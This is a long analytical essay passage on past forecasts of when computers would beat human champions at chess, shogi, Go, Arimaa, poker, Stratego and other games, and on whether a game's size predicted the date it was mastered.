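Trend extrapolation worked because progress was unusually regular. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examines the rating of the best program each year from 1984 to 2018 on a list kept by the Swedish Chess Computer Association. It finds no sudden jumps equal to ten or more years of normal progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, was worth four years and came when the association started using faster computers and a much stronger program joined the list. Nobody in 1986 could have been sure that progress would stay this steady.

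Many experts did not trust the trend. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, 43 computer scientists and strong players estimated when a program would defeat the world champion. The mean was 2005 among those who named a year, and the median of all answers was apparently about 2000. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who was building Deep Thought, said 1994. Levy said 2014, although his own article had pointed to the 1990s.

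Robert Hyatt, the author of the program Cray Blitz, answered 2000 in the poll but had moved to 2010–2020 by 1993. He explained in the online discussion that he had spent a couple of years on one problem, the isolated passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop and no friendly pawn is near enough to defend. Such a pawn can either win the game or be lost. Hyatt could usually tell which would happen, but his program couldn't search deep enough to find out. He still thought that programs searched deeply enough and lacked the knowledge to judge such positions. This careful argument about the difficulty of writing an evaluation function moved his forecast further from the right answer four years before the match.

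Others in the same discussion gave less reasoning but made better forecasts. Paul Hsieh guessed 1996, which was a year early, but he also offered to bet that the winner would not be IBM's machine. Don Wedding predicted that a computer would win a single game in 1996 and a match in 2020. Deep Blue did beat Kasparov in a game in February 1996, though Kasparov won that match 4–2. Deep Blue won a match against him in 1997, 23 years before Wedding's date.

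### Shogi

Shogi has a much larger game tree than chess, mainly because players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. Hitoshi Matsubara led the development of a shogi system that beat a professional in 2010. In his account of the match, *プロ棋士対コンピュータ将棋* (Professional Players Versus Computer Shogi), he uses the size of the tree to explain why shogi programs took longer than chess programs to become strong. Igami gives a similar explanation based on the number of positions.

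But shogi programmers also started much later. A chess program appeared on paper in 1951, and Takenobu Takizawa (not the Takizawa who solved Othello) wrote the first shogi program in 1974. A program beat the reigning shogi champion in 2017. The time from the first program to beating the champion was 46 years in chess and 43 in shogi. Shogi programmers had the advantage of faster computers and could borrow methods from chess. Even so, the late start can account for the whole delay between the two games. Matsubara himself mentions the late start, and adds that research on games had little standing in Japan until the late 1990s.

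Yoshiharu Habu, one of shogi's greatest champions, made the best early forecast for the game. Asked in 1996 when a computer would beat him, he answered 2015.

Computer scientists were more optimistic. In 2008 the Information Processing Society of Japan adopted a plan to beat a top professional, ideally Habu, in 2010, the society's fiftieth anniversary. Matsubara and two colleagues, who had come up with the idea, intended to beat a women's professional in early 2009 and a male professional that autumn. But their likely sponsor withdrew, they could not find another because of the financial crisis, and they managed only one match in time. In October 2010 their system, Akara 2010, beat the women's champion Ichiyo Shimizu. It ran four programs on more than a hundred computers and chose its moves by a weighted vote.

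After that match Matsubara predicted that programs would be able to beat top professionals by 2015 at the latest. He could base this on past progress, as programs had reached the lowest amateur dan, or master grade, in the mid-1990s and had then gained about one dan every two years. At that pace they would reach fifth dan in about 2003, and Takizawa's *Computer Shogi 2000 through 2004* rates the best programs at about that level.

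Much of the later progress came from a change of method. Kunihito Hoki, a chemist, developed the program Bonanza in his spare time in 2005. Its evaluation function had 50 million parameters, far too many to set by hand, so the program learned them from 50,000 professional games. Igami writes that most later shogi programs copied the method. Habu could not have known in 1996 that Hoki would do this, so his date must have been accurate partly by luck.

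Shogi programs won three of five games against professionals and drew one in 2013, then won four of five in 2014. In *コンピュータ将棋プロジェクトの終了宣言* (Matsubara, 2015), the society declared its computer shogi project over. According to an analysis cited there, programs had caught up with the top professionals by February 2015, in the sense that they would probably win more games than they lost over a long series. No top professional had played a program since the project began, and the professionals' association had barred its members from playing programs without permission since 2005.

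The match with a reigning champion took place in 2017, when the program Ponanza won both games against Amahiko Sato, the Meijin titleholder. The professional player Kazuki Kimura, in *人工知能について思うこと* (Thoughts on Artificial Intelligence), says that the organizers gave each side five hours because three was rather short and six would tire a human player. Habu's date was right if statistical parity counts as mastery, but two years early if mastery requires winning a match.

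### Chinese chess

The one clear dated forecast for Chinese chess appeared in ICGA Journal in 2004, when Shi-Jim Yen and colleagues wrote that a program would defeat a top human player before 2010. They based the date on how much the best programs had improved over the previous twenty years. They used complexity to predict the order in which programs would master games. Because the complexity of Chinese chess lies between that of chess and Go, they expected it to be the next popular chess-like game in which programs would beat top players.

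The forecast is imprecise about the opponent. Yen and colleagues wrote "a human top player", while the journal's editor described it as a forecast about the world champion. A program could have met the first standard years before the second. The forecast's error is blank in the table below because scoring it would require a dated result against a player of the specified rank.

### How accurate the forecasts were

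The errors in the table are differences between calendar years. For a forecast that something would not happen before a certain year, the error is a minimum.

| Event | Forecaster | Made | Date given | Reasoning | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program beats Levy (1989) | Levy | 1968 | Not before 1978 | Confidence in his own play | Correct |
| Program rated 2400 (1988) | Levy | 1973 | Not before 2000 | Not stated | 12 years late |
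| Program beats a grandmaster (1988) | Kasparov | 1988 | Not before 2000 | Not stated | 12 years late |
| Program beats chess champion (1997) | Simon | 1957 | By 1967 | General progress in AI | 30 years early |
| | Thompson | 1981 | 2006–2011 | Limits of brute force | 9–14 years late |
| | Levy, as reported in 1993 | 1986 | 1994 | Rating trend | 3 years early |
| | Levy, as recalled in 2016 | 1986 | 1997 | Same article | None |
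| | Poll of 43, median | 1989 | About 2000 | Varied | 3 years late |
| | Poll of 43, mean | 1989 | 2005 | Varied | 8 years late |
| | Levy, in the poll | 1989 | 2014 | Not stated | 17 years late |
| | Deep Thought team | 1990 | 1992 | Speed and search depth | 5 years early |
| | Hyatt | 1993 | 2010–2020 | Weak evaluation functions | 13–23 years late |
| Program beats shogi champion (2017) | Habu | 1996 | 2015 | Not stated | 2 years early |
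| | Information Processing Society of Japan | 2008 | 2010 | Pooled programs, fast hardware | 7 years early |
| | Matsubara | About 2011 | By 2015 | Steady improvement | 2 years early |
| Program beats top Chinese chess player | Yen and colleagues | 2004 | Before 2010 | Twenty-year trend | – |

The errors in the chess forecasts depend heavily on treating 1997 as the year of mastery. Levy (1997) concluded after the match that Deep Blue was among the world's top four players, alongside Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. Matsubara thinks Kasparov was probably still the stronger player and lost because he cracked under pressure in the last game. Leading players drew several matches against programs in 2002 and 2003, and the program Deep Fritz did not beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, until 2006, when it won 4–2.

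Jay Whitley, who started the 1993 discussion, interpreted the question as asking when a computer would be demonstrably superior to the champion. By that standard, 2006 is a better date than 1997. The mean answer in the 1989 poll is then off by only a year and Thompson's range includes the right year, while the date from Levy's rating trend is twelve years too early. The trend predicted when ratings would cross, but it was less informative about when programs would win reliably, because that also depends on how fast they improve once they are level with the champion.

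Hindsight makes some forecasters look better than they were. In 2016 Levy called most of his public predictions "spot on", apart from those about Go, but he did not mention his 1973 forecast or his answer in the 1989 poll. Larry Kaufman's answer in the poll, 1995, was only two years out, but this is weak evidence of skill because a group of 43 people is likely to include someone who is nearly right. The poll's median is better evidence because nobody could have picked it out afterwards for being close.

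Steven Edwards, another participant in the online discussion, had a similar record. In 1985 he bet $50 that a program would reach a rating of 2400 by the end of 1990, and he won. He then bet double or nothing that a program would reach world champion status by the end of 1995. No program had beaten the champion in a match by then, so the first bet alone would make him seem a better forecaster than he was.

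No record shows that any of the dates in the table came from the number of positions or the size of the game tree. People cited size to explain why shogi had taken longer than chess, or to guess which game would be next. The branching factor was used in the Deep Thought forecast to convert speed into search depth, and that conversion was sound. The forecast failed because an extra ply turned out to be worth much less than 200 points at Kasparov's level.

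## Go, Arimaa and Havannah: games thought too large for computers

At least one forecast for Go based its date on the size of the game, which no chess forecast in the record did. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, Go became the standard example of a game too large for computers, and predictions of when computers would master it were more than eighty years apart.

### The dated forecasts for Go

Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, made the longest forecast. Smithsonian magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* quotes him as telling The New York Times in 1997 that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". He reasoned that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of practice. Three years earlier, Allis had made almost the same observation but concluded only that people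 would stay ahead for at least another decade. The observation shows that programs were weak, but not whether they would take ten years or a hundred to catch up. In a 2016 article reprinted by the Deccan Herald, Hut admitted, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction."

Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, did start from the size of the game. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he argued that brute force could produce a world-champion Go machine within ten years. His calculation went as follows:

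1. Go has at least 200 moves per position and chess has about 38. Alpha-beta search cuts the growth per ply to about the square root of these numbers. A further technique, null-move pruning, abandons a line if the player would still be well ahead after passing, and Hsu reckoned that it cuts the growth to about the fourth root. For Go that is 3.8 per ply, compared with 6.2 for a chess program using alpha-beta alone. A machine as fast as Deep Blue could therefore look 12 ply ahead in Go, as Deep Blue did in chess.
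2. Scoring the final positions costs much more in Go, because the program has to work out which groups of stones will survive. Hsu estimated that this would take between a thousand and a million extra positions each time, even if the program reused earlier results wherever it could.
3. A modern chip could be 100 times as fast as Deep Blue, 480 such chips would be 100 times faster again, and ten years of progress would add another factor of 100. The total is a millionfold speed-up, enough to pay for the scoring.

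Go's larger tree costs nothing extra in this calculation. The whole millionfold speed-up goes on evaluating positions.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, within the ten years Hsu had predicted, but it did not use his method. *The Mystery of Go* (Levinovitz, 2014) reports that Hsu doubted Monte Carlo techniques, which judge positions by playing out random games, would matter much in beating the best players, but AlphaGo relied on them. Hsu's guess about hardware was closer than his calculation. He thought a trillion positions a second, 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, might be enough, and by the estimate given earlier AlphaGo used about 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power.

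In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the strength of programs and reportedly predicted that they would overtake people in four years, which was one year too early. A rough reconstruction also gives 2015. The higher amateur ranks in Go, called dan, are about one handicap stone apart, and each handicap stone gives the weaker player an extra move at the start. The program Zen reached 5 dan on the KGS server in June 2011, according to the forum thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012). Top professionals are equivalent to about 9 dan on the scale used by computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Programs had been gaining roughly a stone a year, so the remaining four stones would take until 2015.

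But progress stalled and then jumped instead of staying on that line, and Yamashita's date was nearly right because the two roughly cancelled out. Nobuo Araki's doctoral thesis, *囲碁に対する2つの情報工学的アプローチ* (Two Information-Engineering Approaches to Go, 2017), says that programs hardly improved between about 2012 and 2015. A 2015 poster from the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) still rated them at amateur 5 or 6 dan and said Go was far harder for computers than shogi.

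In 2014 Levinovitz asked Rémi Coulom, whose program Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with a four-stone handicap, when a machine would win without one. Coulom answered "maybe ten years", adding that he did not like to make predictions. He gave no reasoning, but closing a four-stone gap in ten years means gaining 0.4 stones a year, a reasonable guess given that progress had just slowed.

An audience polled by show of hands in June 2012 was even more pessimistic. At a celebration of Alan Turing's centenary attended by many Turing Award winners, a moderator asked when computers would win at Go, starting at about 90 years and going down in tens. Only one person chose less than ten years. Ken Thompson had just reminded the audience how over-optimistic others had been about chess. The question was also ambiguous, since "50 years" could mean either within 50 years or about 50 years from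 then.

The best evidence that a change was coming appeared in December 2014. Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained a neural network on professional games. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, it won 86% of its games against GNU Go, a traditional program, without using any search. That month, MIT Technology Review ran a headline saying that neural networks looked set to beat the best human players. In 2015 Michael Bowling, who led the work on limit poker, predicted superhuman Go programs within five years.

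| Forecaster | Made | Date given | Reasoning | Error against 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allis | 1994 | Not before about 2004 | Programs could not gain experience | Correct |
| Hut | 1997 | 2097 or later | Novices soon beat programs | 81 years late |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 2007 | By 2017 | Search costs and faster hardware | Correct |
| Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 | Trend in playing strength | 1 year early |
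| Coulom | 2014 | About 2024 | Not stated | 8 years late |
| Bowling | 2015 | By 2020 | Not stated | Correct |

The three correct forecasts gave limits, which are easier to get right than a particular year. A different date for mastery changes little. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world.

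In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, which introduced AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) say that people had thought the program's result was at least a decade away. Coulom had thought so, but Yamashita, Hsu and Bowling had not.

### A Go board smaller than chess

Changing the size of the board tests whether size was what held Go programs back. On a 9-by-9 board, Go is smaller than chess by both of the usual measures. It has about 10³⁸ legal positions, while chess has 4.8 × 10⁴⁴. Players could fill all 81 points in 81!, or about 6 × 10¹²⁰, different orders, which is fewer than the usual estimate of 10¹²³ for chess. (Captures can make games longer, but most end well before the board is full.) Only the branching factor is larger, starting at 81 and falling by about one with each stone. Albert Zobrist, who wrote the first Go program in 1968, considered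 the small board comparable to chess in complexity.

Computers were weak at 9-by-9 Go for decades, although its size suggested they would master it no later than chess. Bernd Brügmann's *Monte Carlo Go*, from the early 1990s, describes a program that played at about 25 kyu on the small board, near the bottom of a scale that starts at 30 kyu. The program knew only the rules, so it was not the best of its day. But according to *Current Frontiers in Computer Go* (Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues, 2010), no program beat a professional in even one game on the small board until 2007, ten years after Deep Blue's match.

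Most of the dates in this table come from Rimmel and colleagues. Those for 2014 come from *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014).

| Year | 9 × 9 board | 19 × 19 board |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | – | A leading program loses with 29 handicap stones |
| 2007 | MoGo beats a professional in a fast game | – |
| 2008 | MoGo beats a professional in a slow game | Programs beat professionals with nine, then eight, then seven stones |
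| 2009 | Fuego beats Chou Chun-hsun, a top professional | MoGo beats Chou with seven stones, but months later every program loses to him with seven |
| 2014 | Best programs level with the best humans | Best program needs about four stones |
| 2016 | – | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol without a handicap |

Martin Müller, the human winner of the 1998 game, later helped write Fuego. He discussed the game in a 2002 survey of the field. The survey's companion page, *Two Representative Computer Go Games*, explains that tournaments between programs hid much of Go's complexity because the programs played cautiously. The large handicap tested them more severely. Silver and colleagues cite Müller's survey for the belief that Go was too complex for anyone to write a good evaluation function.

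Poor evaluation also explains why programs were weak on the small board. A program could search 9-by-9 Go almost as deeply as chess, but it could not quickly judge which stones would survive.

### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Monte Carlo tree search, which reached Go around 2006, avoids this problem by replacing the evaluation function with statistics from simulated games. The program repeats four steps for as long as it has time:

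1. Starting from the current position, it follows the most promising moves through the tree it has built so far, until it reaches a position outside the tree.
2. From there it plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. It records the win or loss for every move it followed through the tree.
4. It adds the new position to the tree.

To decide which moves are promising, the program gives each move the score

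W/n + C √(log N / n),

where n is the number of simulations that have tried the move, W is how many of them won, and N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position. The constant C controls how much the program explores.

Suppose C is 1 and one move has won 65 of 100 simulations while another has won 4 of 10. Their scores are 0.65 + 0.22 = 0.87 and 0.40 + 0.69 = 1.09. The program tries the second move next, even though it has won less often, because ten simulations are too few to judge it. If that move goes on to win 20 of 50 simulations, its score falls to 0.72 and the program returns to the first move. At the end it plays the move with the most wins. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that a move with 65,000 wins in 100,000 simulations is a safer choice than one with 7 wins in 10.

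Monte Carlo tree search weakens the link between the branching factor and the computation a search needs. In an alpha-beta search, that computation multiplies with each ply. Monte Carlo tree search adds one position at a time to its tree and can follow a good line deep into the game while spending little time on the others. The time each simulation takes depends mainly on the length of the game rather than the number of moves available at each turn.

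The basic formula still has some trouble with large boards, because it gives an infinite score to any move with no simulations. A program with 250 legal moves therefore has to try all 250 once before it can return to the best of them. Rimmel and colleagues describe a remedy called progressive widening. The program ranks the moves in advance, for example by how often professionals play them in similar patterns, and after n simulations it considers only the best n^K, with K usually between ¼ and ½. After 10,000 simulations, it considers 10 to 100 of the 250 moves. Another technique gives a move credit for wins in which the program played it later in the simulation, so each simulated game provides information about roughly half the points on the board.

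Strong programs also avoided purely random simulations. MoGo tended to answer the previous move with a nearby move that matched a stored pattern. But simulations still misjudged some positions badly. When two groups of stones are each trying to capture the other, a good player may see that one side has already won, while the simulations put each side's chance at about 50%. Rimmel and colleagues blame well-understood weaknesses like this one for the programs' losses on the full board.

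The new method also let Go programs benefit more from faster hardware. According to computer-go.info, extra processing power had little effect on Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, although it was still making chess programs stronger. After 2006 it helped in Go too, because programmers could run more simulations in parallel.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks that predicted which moves were worth considering and who was likely to win. Silver and colleagues trained the networks in three stages.

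DeepMind began with a policy network, which gives a probability for each legal move in a position. It trained the network on 30 million positions from games on the KGS server, adjusting the weights to make the human player's move more probable. The network predicted the human move 57.0% of the time in games it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group.

Next, they copied this network and improved the copy by having it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's moves less likely. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

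Finally, they trained a value network to predict the winner from a position. When they used all the positions from human games, the network memorized the results, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same outcome. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They solved this by training on one position from each of 30 million self-play games, which gave errors of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The network was then nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the self-play policy, and took 15,000 times less computation.

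During a game, AlphaGo follows the tree by choosing the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the move's average result so far, N is now the number of times the search has tried the move, and P is the probability the policy network gave it. Suppose two moves have the same average result, but the network gives one a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.001. The search will try the likely move about 400 times before it tries the unlikely one. It therefore spends almost no time on most of Go's 250 legal moves, and adding more bad moves to the rules would barely slow the program down.

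The value network addresses the length of the game, the other half of the problem. When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the network's estimate with the result of one fast simulation, then updates Q for every move on the path. After the search, it plays the move it tried most often. Weighting the two estimates equally worked best, but AlphaGo was stronger than every other program even when it used only the value network's estimate.

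Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone after giving it four stones, a handicap equal to about four years of progress at the old rate. A version running on many machines beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015.

Go has a larger game tree than chess, but AlphaGo examined fewer positions per second than Deep Blue, so a larger search does not explain its strength. AlphaGo's policy network took 3 milliseconds to process a position, so the 176 graphics processors in the large version could handle about 59,000 positions a second if each took one at a time. Deep Blue examined 200 million a second, which is thousands of times as many, though the comparison is rough.

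### Arimaa: a game designed to be hard

Omar Syed, a computer engineer, invented Arimaa in 2002 because of Deep Blue's victory. He intended it to be as interesting as chess for people but harder for computers. People can play it with a chess set. Syed offered $10,000 for a program that could defeat the top human player before 2020 (Syed, 2015).

In Arimaa, each player has sixteen pieces, from a single elephant down to eight rabbits, and wins by getting a rabbit to the far side of the board. In one turn a player can make up to four steps, each moving a piece to a neighbouring square. Stronger pieces can push, pull or freeze weaker ones. These steps combine into about 17,000 possible moves per turn, 68 times as many as in Go. By the earlier ply calculation, each extra turn of alpha-beta search multiplies the work by about 130, so a millionfold speed-up allows fewer than three extra turns, compared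 with five in Go and nearly eight in chess.

A forecaster using the branching factor would therefore have expected computers to master Arimaa much later than Go. But David Wu's program Sharp, running on ordinary desktop hardware, won the Arimaa prize in April 2015, eleven months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Sharp beat three strong players, winning seven of nine games.

Wu (2015), in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, describes a program built much like a chess engine. It used alpha-beta search and relied on several ways to avoid wasted work:

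- Different orders of steps often lead to the same position, so the program stored its results and reused them.
- A move that refuted one line was likely to refute similar ones, so the program tried it early elsewhere. In Arimaa this alone makes the search tens or hundreds of times faster, or more.
- Wu had earlier trained a program to rank moves using the games of expert players. In 2015 Sharp gained better ways of spotting good moves, which made it safe to search low-ranked moves less deeply and return to them only if they looked good.

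Wu also worked hard on the evaluation function. In fast games against its own older versions, Sharp gained at least 200 Elo before the 2014 competition and another 400 before the 2015 one. Hardware can't explain a gain of 400 points in a year. Wu told Harvard's engineering school that one of that year's experiments had led to a huge improvement, which he attributed to luck. Nobody could have predicted from the rules of the game when that experiment would happen.

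Monte Carlo tree search had transformed Go, but two programmers tried it for Arimaa in 2009 without significant success, even though both games had far too many moves for a full search.

Wu also explains that the branching factor is a poor guide to champion-level play because a large number of moves makes a game harder for people too. In Wu's view, two features of Arimaa helped people: the board changes slowly, which makes it easier to plan ahead, and captures are harder to force than in chess, so long-term judgement matters more.

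Supporters of size measures have two good replies. First, Arimaa has few positions for a game with so many moves. Its pieces can be placed on the 64 squares in about 10⁴³ ways, slightly fewer than in chess, so a forecaster who counted positions instead of moves would not have expected computers to take longer to master Arimaa than Go. Second, the human standard was lower, because people had played Arimaa for only thirteen years and were still improving their strategy, while Go players had centuries of accumulated knowledge. Wu thought that Sharp was at least close to the top players and had probably needed some luck to win.

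### Havannah

In 2002 Havannah's inventor, Christian Freeling, made a bet much like Syed's, that no program would beat him at the game within ten years. He lost the bet in 2012. In Havannah two players take turns placing stones on a hexagonal board, trying to form a ring or to connect certain edges or corners. The full-size board has 271 cells, so a player has about as many moves to choose from as in Go.

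The terms of the bet favoured the programs, which needed to win only one game out of ten. That is well short of champion-level play, but the terms also show how safe Freeling thought the bet was. Monte Carlo tree search did not exist when he made it. By 2010, Rimmel and colleagues were mentioning Havannah alongside Go as a game in which refinements of the method worked well. As with 9-by-9 Go, programs started to win within a few years of getting a suitable method, while the board stayed the same size.

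### Separating size from missing methods

Computers beat the Go champion about nineteen years after they beat the chess champion, and the size measures do suggest that Go should come later. But Go programmers also started later. Chess took 46 years from the first program on paper to a win against the champion, shogi took 43, and Go took 48, from Zobrist's program in 1968 to AlphaGo. The late start can therefore account for almost all of the delay. Go programmers had much faster computers for most of those years and still needed as long, which is some evidence that size made Go harder. However, fewer people worked on Go, and we can't tell from the dates alone how much each factor mattered.

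Varying hardware, method and board size separately gives better evidence. If a game's size is the obstacle, faster hardware should help even when the method stays the same, but it hardly helped in Go between 2000 and 2006. If a method is missing, programs should be weak even on small boards and should improve quickly on every board once the method arrives, as happened in Go. The weakness on the small board is especially strong evidence because professionals train on the large board, so they were probably no stronger on the small one.

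Size mattered much more once programmers had a method that worked. In August 2009 the same generation of programs could beat Chou on the 9-by-9 board but lost to him on the full board even with seven extra stones. Winning on the full board on equal terms took seven more years and another new method. Size correctly predicted which board would come first, as it did for solving Hex, but the difference of 132 orders of magnitude in the number of positions did not show that the wait would be seven years.

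A forecaster would have estimated that wait better from handicaps. A few months before those losses, MoGo had beaten Chou with a seven-stone handicap, and in 2012 Zen beat another top professional with four stones. A line through those two wins reaches zero in 2016. But programs still needed about four stones in 2014, so a forecaster drawing the line that year would have predicted about 2021.

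## Across many games, were larger ones mastered later?

Broadly, yes. Computers mastered checkers before chess and chess before Go, which is also the order of their sizes. Spearman's rank correlation measures how good the match is. To calculate it, rank n games by size and again by the date of champion-level play, take the difference d between each game's two ranks, and work out

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

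As with the solved games, ρ is 1 if the games were mastered in order from smallest to largest, about 0 if size and order were unrelated, and negative if larger games tended to be mastered first.

### Seven board games

The test needs a date of mastery for each game, and four of these dates are clear. For chess, Arimaa and Go, they are the dates of the wins by Deep Blue, Sharp and AlphaGo. For Othello, the date is August 1997. *Games solved* (Hsu, 2013) records that the program Logistello beat the reigning world champion 6–0 that year.

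The other three dates are less certain. Chinook became checkers champion in August 1994, but only because Tinsley fell ill and withdrew after six draws. Shogi programs beat the champion in 2017 but had probably matched him by February 2015. People often give 2006 for Chinese chess, but in 2013 Hsu still listed the game as in progress, with programs at professional 7-dan level in 2007. Any date between August 1997 and April 2015 leaves Chinese chess in fourth place.

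| Game | Game-tree complexity | Rank by size | Champion-level play | Rank by date | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 10³¹ | 1 | 1994 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Othello | 10⁵⁸ | 2 | August 1997 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Chess | 10¹²³ | 3 | May 1997 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese chess | 10¹⁵⁰ | 4 | 2006 (uncertain) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shogi | 10²²⁶ | 5 | 2017 | 7 | −2 | 4 |
| Go | 10³⁶⁰ | 6 | 2016 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
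| Arimaa | 10⁴⁰² | 7 | 2015 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The squares add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/336 = 0.82. If we rank the games by number of positions instead, Arimaa drops to third place, the squares add up to 12 and ρ is 0.79.

Both correlations depend on doubtful dates. Moving shogi's date to February 2015 raises the correlation for tree size to 0.93 and lowers the correlation for positions to 0.71. Leaving out Chinese chess gives 0.71 for tree size and 0.77 for positions. Both correlations are strong in every version.

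### Why seven games prove little

If tree size had nothing to do with the order in which games were mastered, a correlation of 0.82 or more would be unlikely, because only 86 of the 5,040 possible orders of seven games match the order of tree size that closely. But this calculation is valid only if whoever chose the games didn't know the results. These seven are famous largely because computers beat people at them, and a list drawn up afterwards tends to leave out games that don't fit the pattern. Even within this list, the three games with the largest trees were mastered in reverse order of size.

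Experts predicted much of this order in advance, which partly answers the charge of hindsight. In 1990 Allis and colleagues expected that by 2000 programs would be above champion level in checkers and Othello, at champion level in chess, at grandmaster level in Chinese chess and at amateur level in Go. That ranking follows tree size, from smallest to largest. But the forecasters didn't rely on size alone. They put backgammon above champion level although its tree is larger than that of chess, and 10 × 10 draughts below Othello although its tree is slightly smaller. They also knew how well programs already played, which might have given them the same order without any measure of tree size.

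The date of mastery also depends on how much effort each game received. No program could have mastered Arimaa before Syed invented it in 2002, so its late date is weak evidence of difficulty. A fairer measure is the time from the first program to a win over the top players, which was 46 years for chess, 43 for shogi, 48 for Go and at most 13 for Arimaa. The rank correlation between this time and tree size is −0.4. For the number of positions it is still positive, at 0.8, but four games are too few to distinguish either result from chance.

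A correct order also doesn't predict when each game will be mastered. In 1998 a forecaster could have plotted the years when checkers, Othello and chess were mastered against the sizes of their game trees, and drawn a line through the points. The line rises by one year for every 42 orders of magnitude in tree size. It puts shogi in 2000, 17 years too early, and Go in 2003, 13 years too early.

### Poker and the size of a bet

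All seven games let both players see the whole board. But in Texas hold'em each player holds two private cards, so a player with two aces could be facing any of 1,225 hands. Those 1,225 states form one information set.

Hidden cards also make it harder to say what a good action is. In poker, unlike in chess, the best action depends on what the player would have done with other cards. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100. The opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. The opponent should fold if the player bluffs less often than that, and call if the player bluffs more often. The value of a bluff therefore depends on how often the player makes the same bet with a strong hand.

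In January 2017 the program Libratus beat four professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em over 120,000 hands. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, had counted 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ information sets in that version of the game, in which players start with $20,000 and the larger of the two forced opening bets is $100. The version used in an earlier competition, with $400 to start and a larger forced bet of $2, has 1.4 × 10⁴⁸ information sets, 113 orders of magnitude fewer. In both versions players start with 200 times the larger forced bet and can bet any whole number of dollars, so the only difference is how finely they can divide their money.

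A forecaster would therefore have ranked no-limit poker next to either Chinese chess or Go, depending on the value of a chip. Johanson doubts that a program with $20,000 gains much from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet. Programmers can treat such bets as the same, which removes most of the game's apparent size.

### Stratego

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) put the size of Stratego's game tree at 10⁵³⁵, or 10¹⁷⁵ times that of Go's, in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Their program DeepNash, built at DeepMind, played at expert but not yet champion level, winning 42 of 50 ranked games on the online platform Gravon and coming third in the platform's rankings.

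A program called Ataraxos reached champion level at Stratego in 2025 (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, 2025). It won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer. Training cost a few thousand dollars, about 1/500 of the computing cost of DeepNash. Goodman and colleagues estimated in 2020 that one training run of AlphaZero cost at least $250,000. Stratego was much cheaper to learn despite its far larger game tree, though chips had also improved in the meantime.

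Sokota and colleagues explain the long wait by the amount of hidden information. The best poker programs had to account for every hand a player might hold, and there are only 1,326. A Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, which is far too many to list. Ataraxos avoids listing them:

1. It learns to play through self-play. Early in training it makes large changes to its strategy but also has a strong incentive to keep its moves varied, and it reduces both over time. This prevents the strategy from going round in circles, as players of rock-paper-scissors can when each keeps adapting to the other's last choice.
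2. A second network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what the player has seen so far.
3. Before each move, the program draws plausible arrangements from this network, plays out its candidate moves up to 40 ply ahead and shifts towards those that do best.

This is a reasonable case for a size measure, though not for the size of the whole game. The number of hidden arrangements explains why the poker methods of 2017 didn't work for Stratego, but not why the new method came when it did. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with 8 pieces a side, each player has only about 10¹² possible arrangements. Yet no program had outperformed the top players at Barrage either until Sokota and colleagues applied the same techniques to it. As with Go on the 9 × 9 board, success at the smaller game came only with a suitable method, although fewer people had worked on Barrage.

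### StarCraft II and Dota 2

In StarCraft II, players build bases and command armies in real time, and in Dota 2, two teams of five characters fight to destroy each other's base. Both games hide much of the map from players. According to Goodman and colleagues, a StarCraft II player has about 10⁸ possible actions at each step when playing through the screen, and makes more than 100,000 decisions in a game. Multiplying the options at every decision gives a game tree of about 10^800,000 possible sequences of actions. The same calculation for Dota 2, with about 10⁵ actions per step, gives 10^500,000.

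Programs reached a high level in Dota 2 and StarCraft II in 2019, six years before Stratego. OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions, though with a restricted choice of characters. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, StarCraft II's top league, which is well short of beating the best player.

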